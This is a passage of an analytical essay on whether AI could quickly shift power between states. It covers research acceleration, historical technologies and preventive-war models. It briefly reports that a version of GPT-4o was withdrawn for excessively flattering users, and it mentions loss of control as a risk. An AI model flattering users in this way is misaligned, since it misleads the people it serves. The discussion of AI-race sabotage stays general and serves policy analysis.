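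It would be wrong to treat this as a precise measurement.

 

The calculation assumes that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort has probably also grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

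Progress could also be dangerously fast without sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* uses a more abstract model to show that rapid progress and self-amplification can each occur without the other being visible. In the model, several organisations that share their improvements can start self-amplification together even if none could alone. A government that inspected each one separately might miss it.

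Forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters have answered different questions. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) whether the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. METR's low forecasts and Clark's high one could both be right, because AI might do all the work of building its successor even if each improvement is harder than the last.

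### From research to usable technology

AI has already produced some scientific advances much earlier than past trends suggested. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of predicting protein shapes. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved soon afterward. Another AI system identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

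These were computer predictions, however. A chemist still has to make each material, and an engineer has to test whether it is useful in a missile or a tank. If those steps take as long as before, a huge list of candidates may speed up weapons development only slightly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would cause delays, but doubt that these would prevent a century of progress in a decade. Fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as ever. Where experiments were scarce, AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing the best ones and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to run them.

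In one version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research increasingly has to wait for experiments that scientists can only do one after another. Ten million times as much research effort then speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear on those assumptions.

AI research has bottlenecks too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster than companies can test them, the extra ideas add little. Improving only part of the process also has a limited effect. If two necessary steps cost the same and AI makes one free, the total cost falls by only half.

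The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their category of "normal" technologies includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. Organisations must change how they work before they benefit from a new technology, and they adopt it especially cautiously where mistakes could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects on the economy to unfold over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

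Ordinary business provides good evidence for this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three.

But some security risks don't depend on ordinary businesses adopting AI. AI companies can adopt their own models almost immediately, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests. A state could use AI to find a way into a rival's networks without waiting for hospitals or insurers to adopt it. Generous and colleagues give code-breaking as an example of a problem for which a computer can easily check whether a solution works. Six mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each promising new approach, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand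 approaches for a few hundred dollars. Most would be useless, but one success could be enough. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they note that a country that made one would probably keep it secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore more persuasive about threats that require factories, trained soldiers or economy-wide changes than about threats from software that a few people can use as soon as it works.

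### Whether governments must fall behind

Defence planners assume they have a rough idea of what science will make possible during a weapon's life. American shipbuilders formally began the first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years. Generous and colleagues fear that if AI accelerates science, an adversary could find ways to defeat such systems faster than the United States can modify them.

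A rival would face many of the same delays if it had to build a new weapon, such as a fleet of underwater drones. The danger is greatest where an attack needs less construction, testing or public consent than the defence against it. For example, someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software can exploit it the same day, while thousands of organisations may take months to install a fix.

Civilian institutions also have delays, some of them deliberate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators had to announce a meeting of their vaccine advisers at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be partly why the meeting took place almost a month after the trial results for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The rule gives the public time to examine a decision, and the public would lose that time if a government abolished the rule to keep pace with AI.

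AI could help governments as well as threaten them. It could summarise evidence, search for weaknesses in their own systems and draft agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building such tools now and to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using them. They still expect human judgement to limit the pace of important decisions. Ord thinks faster AI research would probably speed up the creation of risks more than efforts to reduce them, because safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding would lag behind.

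States also have some control over how fast the technology moves. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They consider politics one reason a technically possible acceleration might never happen. A government can block a data centre more easily than it can rebuild its navy in two years, although it may hesitate if it thinks a rival will go ahead.

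### Kreps and Brundage on the danger of speed

If governments cannot avoid a period of rapid change, they might prefer to get through it as quickly as possible. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes this case in her collection with colleagues, while the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues the opposite.

Kreps starts from the security dilemma. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other's abilities and intentions, and they had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the wait for AGI to be similar, so a shorter wait would leave fewer chances to miscalculate. Once AGI existed, it might make crises less dangerous by simulating how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade. If governments tested their separate systems in similar ways, they might at least agree about which actions were likely to lead to war.

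Her argument assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results, the scale of their training runs or similar signs of progress. She acknowledges that a state revealing this information may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy.

Brundage thinks competition already makes AI companies careless. Companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Better procedures might explain part of the change. If they explained all of it, he argues, companies would be fixing more known faults before release, yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed each company to consider relaxing its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

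He fears that the same pressure would lead armed forces to hand decisions to machines. In what he calls a "flash war", automated systems on both sides would respond to each other so quickly that fighting would escalate before any leader understood what was happening. Diplomats might have no time to intervene. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and Brundage wants governments to prepare for AI crises before one occurs.

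Part of the disagreement comes from different timetables. Kreps, writing in 2025, assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so she was thinking about shortening a long wait. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Someone could reasonably want to shorten a 30-year wait and still object to compressing the last two years of development into six months.

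Faster progress may also make it more dangerous for a government to misjudge a rival's AI. In the table's continuous case with r at 1.5, a government that thought its rival was one year less advanced than it was would underestimate the rival's AI by about a fifth in year 10. In year 18, the same mistake would cause it to miss a fourfold difference. Faster progress would reduce ambiguity only if governments also learned about one another's AI more quickly, and a race gives them reasons to conceal it.

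Most of the benefits Kreps describes seem to come from openness rather than speed. Brundage's remedy also depends on openness, because he proposes common safety standards that outsiders could check, partly by tracking the advanced chips that only a few companies make. Even with a perfect count of chips, inspectors would not know what the owners were using them for or how good their algorithms were. Kreps's worry still applies to a slowdown that nobody could verify, because states would spend longer guessing what their rivals were doing in secret.

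## What earlier general-purpose technologies did to the balance of power

Kreps and Brundage both assume that AGI would change how much power states have. The past three centuries offer some evidence about whether broad technological change does this, and whether it can do so abruptly.

Economists call steam, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies, and many now put AI in the same group. Ding and Dafoe (2021) give the usual definition in *Engines of Power*. Such a technology has a lot of room for improvement, has many different uses across many industries, and produces its full benefits only when related technologies change along with it. Screws don't qualify, because nearly every industry uses them for the same purpose, fastening things together.

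### Industrialisation and the First Opium War

In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch published estimates of countries' shares of world manufacturing since 1750, counting handicrafts as well as factory goods.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
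| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The early figures for Asia are rough, but the reversal is too large to be a measurement error. Industrialisation changed which countries had the means to be powerful, but it did so slowly. Even during Britain's fastest gain, its share of world manufacturing took thirty years to double, and China still made an eighth of the world's manufactures in 1880. Britain industrialised first, but the United States had overtaken it by 1900, and Germany did so before the First World War.

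Crafts (2021) finds in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that steam and electricity both greatly raised productivity, but only after a substantial delay. His earlier work on Britain found that steam contributed very little to productivity growth before 1830 and most after 1850, about eighty years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Crafts thinks the Industrial Revolution mattered mainly because people found a new method of invention, which raised the rate of technical progress from then on. That makes it an interesting precedent for AI, which might also change how people invent things.

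Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, even though China in 1830 still manufactured about three times as much as Britain, on Bairoch's figures, and had about fifteen times as many people. Britain's steamships, including the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, could travel up rivers against the wind and tow sailing warships. In July 1842 British forces took Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain to Beijing crossed the Yangtze, and the Chinese government made peace the following month. It gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

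Total output was therefore a poor guide to who could coerce whom. Britain could also use steam to coerce others before it had transformed the British economy, since a few steamers in the right rivers were enough. Pruet and colleagues make a similar point about the nineteenth century as a whole, citing the historian Daniel Headrick on how steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies.

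It is hard to say how much of the victory Britain owed to industry. Britain already had the world's strongest navy in the age of sail, most of the warships it sent to China were sailing ships, and China's coastal defences were weak. Britain's aims were also limited. The Qing dynasty lost territory and control over its trade but ruled until 1912.

The war came as a shock to China's rulers, but the gap had been widening for decades. In 1793 a British envoy had brought the emperor samples of British manufactured goods, and the emperor replied that China had no need of them. If AI shifted power gradually but in ways that were hard to observe, a rival might also discover suddenly that it had been falling behind for years.

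### Electricity

People often call AI "the new electricity", so electricity's effect on armed forces should be a useful guide to AI's. Ding and Dafoe found surprisingly little research on the subject and wrote a history of it themselves.

In the late nineteenth century, many people expected electricity to produce a weapon that would win wars outright. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace to the world. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would travel hundreds of miles and destroy everything in their path. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, better-aimed guns and radio. In 1904 even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", although Russian forces jammed the radio signals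 of Japanese battleships that same year.

Military uses of radio took decades to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet began to use wireless telegraphy in 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a normal part of operations, because senior officers at sea saw it as a threat to their authority.

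Factories were also slow to benefit from electricity. An owner who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work around that. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Ding and Dafoe partly credit cheap and plentiful electricity for Britain's aircraft production in the First World War. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year.

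If AI follows the same timetable, starting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the effect could come sooner, since some evidence suggests that newer general-purpose technologies take less time to raise productivity.

But a general-purpose technology can hurt a rival before its full effect arrives. During the First World War, Britain intercepted and deciphered a German telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico, and this helped bring the United States into the war. Ding and Dafoe also quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important factor in defeating Germany's submarines. These events took place about twenty years before Germany's air force had a complete set of radios.

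They also hypothesise that a general-purpose technology most favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology, and they test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian army tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, paid for research and was the country's largest buyer of electricity, and its electric mines had damaged two British ships as early as the Crimean War. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers, and it imported essential components. When war cut off those imports, Russian factories could not make the parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could listen to Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men.

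Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which could explain the difference without any special theory of electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, a narrower technology that needs fewer kinds of skill. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as any foreign ones. This suggests that Russia's problem with electricity had a more specific cause than poverty or conservative generals. The comparison is clever, but the evidence is thin, because a poor country may do one difficult thing well for many reasons, and Tannenberg had other causes, including poor coordination between the two Russian commanders. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case supports only limited generalisation.

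### Diffusion and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the lasting gains go to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Many scholars had assumed instead that a country rises by being first to dominate an important new industry, as Britain did in cotton and Germany did in chemicals. Germany had the best chemists before the First World War, but the United States did better in the long run, he argues, because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools in almost every industry. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States put computers to use more widely and Japan never overtook it.

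Ding's theory fits Mitre's view that the first country to reach AGI won't necessarily gain the advantage, because a country with more people who know how to apply it might benefit more. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar view from technologists and policymakers, who thought China was unlikely to beat the United States to major breakthroughs but might be better at putting existing AI into its workflows and weapons.

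In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gives two main reasons why armed forces often fail to adopt innovations that they can see working elsewhere. An innovation may cost too much, especially if no civilian market brings down the price, or it may require more change than an organisation can manage. Horowitz expects such change to be hardest for old organisations that spend little on experiments and define their purpose by one way of fighting. The American navy's trouble with radio fits his account well. He adds that a state that cannot adopt an innovation has other options, such as finding an ally that has it, looking for a way to counter it, or staying neutral.

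In 2018 Horowitz suggested that if commercial companies drive AI development, military uses could spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and other countries, though he allowed that the cost of computing might prevent this. Ding and Dafoe reply that a military can acquire some of a new technology, as an army might buy one dynamo, without adopting it widely.

Advanced AI models seem to spread quickly, but armed forces may not be able to use them. Pruet and colleagues observed in early 2026 that only a few countries produced the most advanced models, although many groups were not far behind. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that assimilation matters more than the technology, and compared an unprepared military to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

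The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Whichever of the United States and China built AGI first would still have to use it for particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail. The report names five ways in which AGI could alter the balance between them: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political effects at home. A country could lose from some of these as well as gain, so building AGI first might even leave it weaker.

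RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight possible futures. According to geopolitic.ro (2025), many organisations develop AGI in "Cold War 2", which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale malfunction leads the world to stop. These scenarios are imagined, so they are little guide to which future is likely, but they show how much might depend on who is allowed to build and use the technology. Ding's theory suggests a complication for "Cold War 2", because AGI open to everyone should help most where many people can apply it, which could well include the United States.

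### Sudden jumps in particular technologies

A slow change in the balance of power could still contain sudden technical advances. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for such advances in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, many of them from people it asked on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It then looked for historical measurements and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

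The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose something has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it should be at 610, but a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 190 units would have taken 95 years, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously did not belong to it.

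*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Most came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all 14, and the paper describes each event.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
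| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
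| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Technology has sometimes advanced abruptly, but most of these advances did little to increase anyone's power, with the clear exceptions of nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. The Paris Gun could not hit anything smaller than a city, so Germany used it mainly to frighten Parisians.

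The results also depend on what the researchers chose to measure. Of 16 trends in a product feature, such as size, 13 had a jump of more than ten years, compared with only two of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons greatly increased the energy in a given weight of explosive but did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. The results also vary with the curve fitted to earlier progress. Warship size had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if ships in general followed that trend, the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years early.

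AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Even in this selection, large and robust jumps averaged about one per trend every thousand years. The group found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in chess program ratings, or from AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

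Grace's account of transatlantic flight may be more useful than the averages. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but this did not speed up travel between continents until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Once gradual progress passed that threshold, the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped to about four times that of the fastest liner. Grace thinks that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that missiles brought in the same way.

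AI could produce jumps like this even if its abilities grow smoothly. Pruet and colleagues describe a military plan that looks harmless for the first several moves but later proves to be a trap. A side that can plan only a few moves ahead doesn't detect it in time. Once its opponent's AI can plan further ahead than such traps usually take, the opponent gains many new ways to deceive that side at about the same time. A government that tracked only average AI performance could miss this jump.

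### Whether AI would follow the pattern

One objection to these comparisons is that steam and electricity replaced muscle, but people still had to train the electricians, redesign the factories and invent radio. If AI could do those jobs, the main causes of delay might disappear. Pruet and colleagues point out that the need for human researchers has always limited the pace of military science. It has also made major advances expensive and fairly visible to rivals.

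Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, writes that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually, and he thinks AI is becoming one of them. But if AI eventually replaced human labour in most fields, he would compare it to the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes the use of "transformative AI" for both levels of change, and says electricity changed society less fundamentally than farming or industry did. By Karnofsky's definition, transformative AI belongs with farming and industry, so the pace at which electricity changed society may be the wrong guide to how fast transformative AI would.

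Some of the delays that slowed electricity's adoption look easier for AI to remove than others. Russia could not find enough electrical engineers in 1914, but a state with AI that could do an engineer's work could make up such a shortage by running more copies of it. The AI might also design the kind of complementary inventions that electricity had to wait for. It would do less to overcome resistance from people like the naval officers who feared for their authority, at least until a defeat or a determined government forced them to give way.

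AI would still require equipment. A state that rents its AI from a foreign company, or buys its chips abroad, could lose access when a war starts, much as Russia lost its imported components. AI might therefore spread through armed forces within a few years, but only in countries with plenty of computing power of their own. That would contradict Ding and Dafoe's timetable but support their hypothesis about industry. Pruet and colleagues consider the case where important thresholds require far more computing than anyone has yet used. Only the United States and perhaps China could then reach them, and other states might become militarily irrelevant. Nobody yet knows whether ten times as much computing would let a country make discoveries decisively faster.

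Replacing labour would also further weaken the link between a country's population and its output, which machines have been weakening since the arrival of steam power. In 1750, China and India made most of the world's goods, largely because most of the world's people lived there. AI with capable robots might nearly end that link, and a country's output would then depend on how quickly it could build more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this could favour authoritarian states, which may save and reinvest more and care less about environmental rules, and could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample. It invested heavily and grew fast for decades, then stagnated because it was poor at innovation. AI might supply the innovation, but whether it would is disputed.

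The Industrial Revolution changed the world more than electricity did, but even it does not support the idea that power could shift within a year or two. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe. No earlier change was both as important as these two and far quicker, so anyone who expects this of AI has to rely on arguments about AI itself.

### What so few cases can show

Historians disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose, but almost all of their lists include steam, electricity and information technology. None of these reordered the great powers within a few years. Three cases are too few to rule out that such abrupt shifts are more likely than not. If each technology had an independent 63 percent chance of causing one, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the three did. The cases do count against near-certainty, because if each chance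 were 90 percent, the probability of no abrupt shift would be one in a thousand.

Even this calculation gives the evidence too much weight. The three cases aren't independent, since computers run on electricity, many power stations use steam to generate it, and much the same countries led in all three. People also usually recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread. And the calculation assumes that AI belongs in the same group, which people who expect faster change from AI deny.

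The causes of the delays are more informative than the number of cases. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI's full economic effect to take time and to depend on how organisations and governments respond. The history of electricity gives good reasons to expect this, and they can be checked as AI develops. If a country with few engineers began fielding complex new systems as fast as a country with many, that would be better evidence against a delay like electricity's than a rise in AI test scores.

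## Rapid shifts of power and the incentive for preventive war

No earlier general-purpose technology moved power between the leading states within a year or two. If AI did, a state losing ground might attack while it still had a good chance of winning. But both governments could foresee this danger, and war would harm them both. The rising state would have good reason to offer its rival concessions, so a theory of preventive war has to explain why such an offer might fail.

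### Why states that could bargain still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thirty years before he wrote about AGI, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders ever fight. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each suffers losses worth 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each country, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon showed that such a division exists under very broad conditions, even if one army is far stronger, because war always causes losses. The lack of a world government to prevent war, or one side's expectation of gain, is therefore not enough to explain a war. A full explanation must also include why the two sides did not reach an agreement that both would have preferred.

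Leaders sometimes know things about their own strength that they cannot credibly reveal. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. AI could create the same difficulty, because a government whose AI can break into a rival's networks cannot easily prove that ability without exposing the weakness, which the rival could then fix.

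War can also happen when both sides have all the relevant information, because neither can guarantee how it will act later. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

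Fearon argues that the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown, even if it does not fear an invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not have made a believable promise to hold back. This made Germany more willing to risk a world war, though Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

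*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) connects this explanation to several others. For example, a state that could win by striking first gives up that advantage if it keeps negotiating, so negotiating itself shifts power to the other side. Powell found a general condition under which such shifts make agreement impossible.

### How large and fast a shift must be

Suppose two states divide a fixed amount of benefits, set at 1, every year. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year and q from next year onwards. The winner takes all the benefits from then on. War leaves the declining state worse off by c and the rising state by d in every year that follows, for instance through ruined cities and lost trade. Leaders value next year's benefits at b times this year's, where b is slightly below 1.

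If the declining state fights now, it can expect an average of p − c a year.

If it waits, the most it can get this year is everything, or 1. From next year the rising state could get 1 − q − d a year by fighting, so it would not keep any agreement that gave it less. That leaves at most q + d a year for the declining state. In an average over time, this year has a weight of 1 − b, and all the later years together have a weight of b. The declining state therefore fights if

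p − c > (1 − b) + b(q + d)

The table shows the results for b = 0.9, with the same cost for both sides. At that value, a cost of 0.1 every year adds up to a full year's benefits, so even the lower-cost wars in the table involve large losses.

| Case | p | q | Yearly cost to each side | Value of fighting now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift, cheaper war | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | War |
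| Sudden shift, costlier war | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Peace is possible |
| First step of a gradual shift | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | Peace is possible |

The last row shows why the speed of the shift matters. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in equal steps over five years, the condition for war never holds, because the rising state can give its rival enough each year to make waiting worthwhile. If the whole fall happens in one year, even giving the rival everything the two states have to divide that year would not be enough.

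Powell's condition is the same inequality, written in terms of what each state could secure by force. If leaders care about the future almost as much as the present, it simplifies to p − q > c + d, so war follows when the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than the combined costs.

In most of his examples, Powell assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits. If patient leaders expect it to destroy a fifth, the declining state's chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points before war becomes unavoidable. If they expect it to destroy half or more, no fall is large enough. This is a strong reason to doubt that leaders would knowingly start a nuclear war just because a rival was pulling ahead, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would try something smaller and hope it didn't escalate.

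War can still occur when the condition for war is not met, because the formula assumes that the declining state gets the best deal its rival could credibly offer. Fearon instead assumes that the rising state takes as much as it can get. Under that assumption, the declining state in the table's costlier war would have nothing after the first year, since accepting nothing is still better than fighting a hopeless war. Waiting would be worth only 0.1 to it and fighting now would be worth 0.2, so it would attack despite the cost. A rising state that wants peace may therefore have to give up gains that it could safely take.

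### When a rival's programme is hard to see

These calculations assume that both governments know how power will shift. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts come from decisions to build weapons, not from economic growth. If everyone can see such a decision, the threat of preventive war can deter it without a war. But if a state can hide its programme, it may hope to finish a weapon before anyone notices, and a rival that suspects this may attack on ambiguous evidence. The attacker can then find that there was no programme, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

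In Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's 2016 model, a state revises its beliefs about a rival's nuclear programme as it receives imperfect intelligence about the programme's progress. The state tolerates the programme while a bomb seems distant and attacks only when it suspects that success is near. A mistaken intelligence report could therefore do the most harm late in a race.

Suppose the declining state in the table's first case is unsure whether its rival's programme will succeed next year, and expects the balance of power to stay as it is if it does not. With yearly costs of 0.1, the state should attack if it puts the chance of success above about 51 percent. With costs of 0.2, it would need to be about 93 percent sure. The exact numbers depend on the example, but doubt about the programme matters much more when war is expensive.

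However, better information does not always prevent war. Powell notes that in the 1930s Britain was deeply uncertain about what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. As British leaders learned more, they became convinced that no concession they were willing to make would be enough. In a race for AI, a government might be reassured to learn that a rival's programme was a commercial product, but alarmed to learn that it was months from a dangerous result.

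### What AI changes

AI could make a shift of power both larger and faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence would speed up every future military innovation, and that a state which alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Whether any lead could be so decisive against nuclear-armed states is disputed. But automated AI research could make a shift that might have taken five years happen in a few months, and in the model this could prevent a bargain even if the total shift were no larger.

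AI progress is harder to observe than a nuclear programme in some ways and easier in others. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are doing or how good its algorithms are, whereas some nuclear facilities serve few other purposes. But most leading AI developers are companies with investors and customers, and they announce much of their progress.

AI might have its largest effect on how much a government must spend and risk to attack a rival. To stop a rival's AI project, a government could use cyberattacks, sabotage power supplies or steal models, all of which take less money and risk than an invasion. If it expected no serious retaliation, it might use these methods after a much smaller shift of power than would justify a war. The rival would then have to decide how to respond, and the two governments might disagree about how serious the attack was.

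Powell describes another route to war that could apply to an AI race. If a state has to spend heavily every year to keep its rival from gaining an advantage, it may eventually prefer a war that could remove the threat permanently. This could happen even if the balance of power never shifted.

Writers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk, mostly because of commitment problems. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have also argued that a preventive attack is unlikely.

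The case for low odds is fairly strong while so much remains uncertain. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to destroy other countries. If a government thought each of these claims was 70 percent likely, assuming the ones before it held, it would see about a one-in-three chance of the outcome it feared most, well below the 51 percent needed for an attack in the less damaging war above. The rival could also spend more on its own AI, steal the leader's secrets or wait for the lead to shrink.

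The doubt about American intentions is less reassuring than the other two, because Fearon's argument does not depend on hostility. A country with no wish to destroy its rival could still drive a much harder bargain over trade, territory or technology. A test result, a stolen document or an unexplained failure in a government's own networks could also convince it within days that its rival was about to succeed.

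A mistaken belief could have the same effect, as Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. His warning weakens any prediction of peace that relies only on what the technology can do, including Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive. It also means companies and politicians may increase the danger by exaggerating how close they are to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

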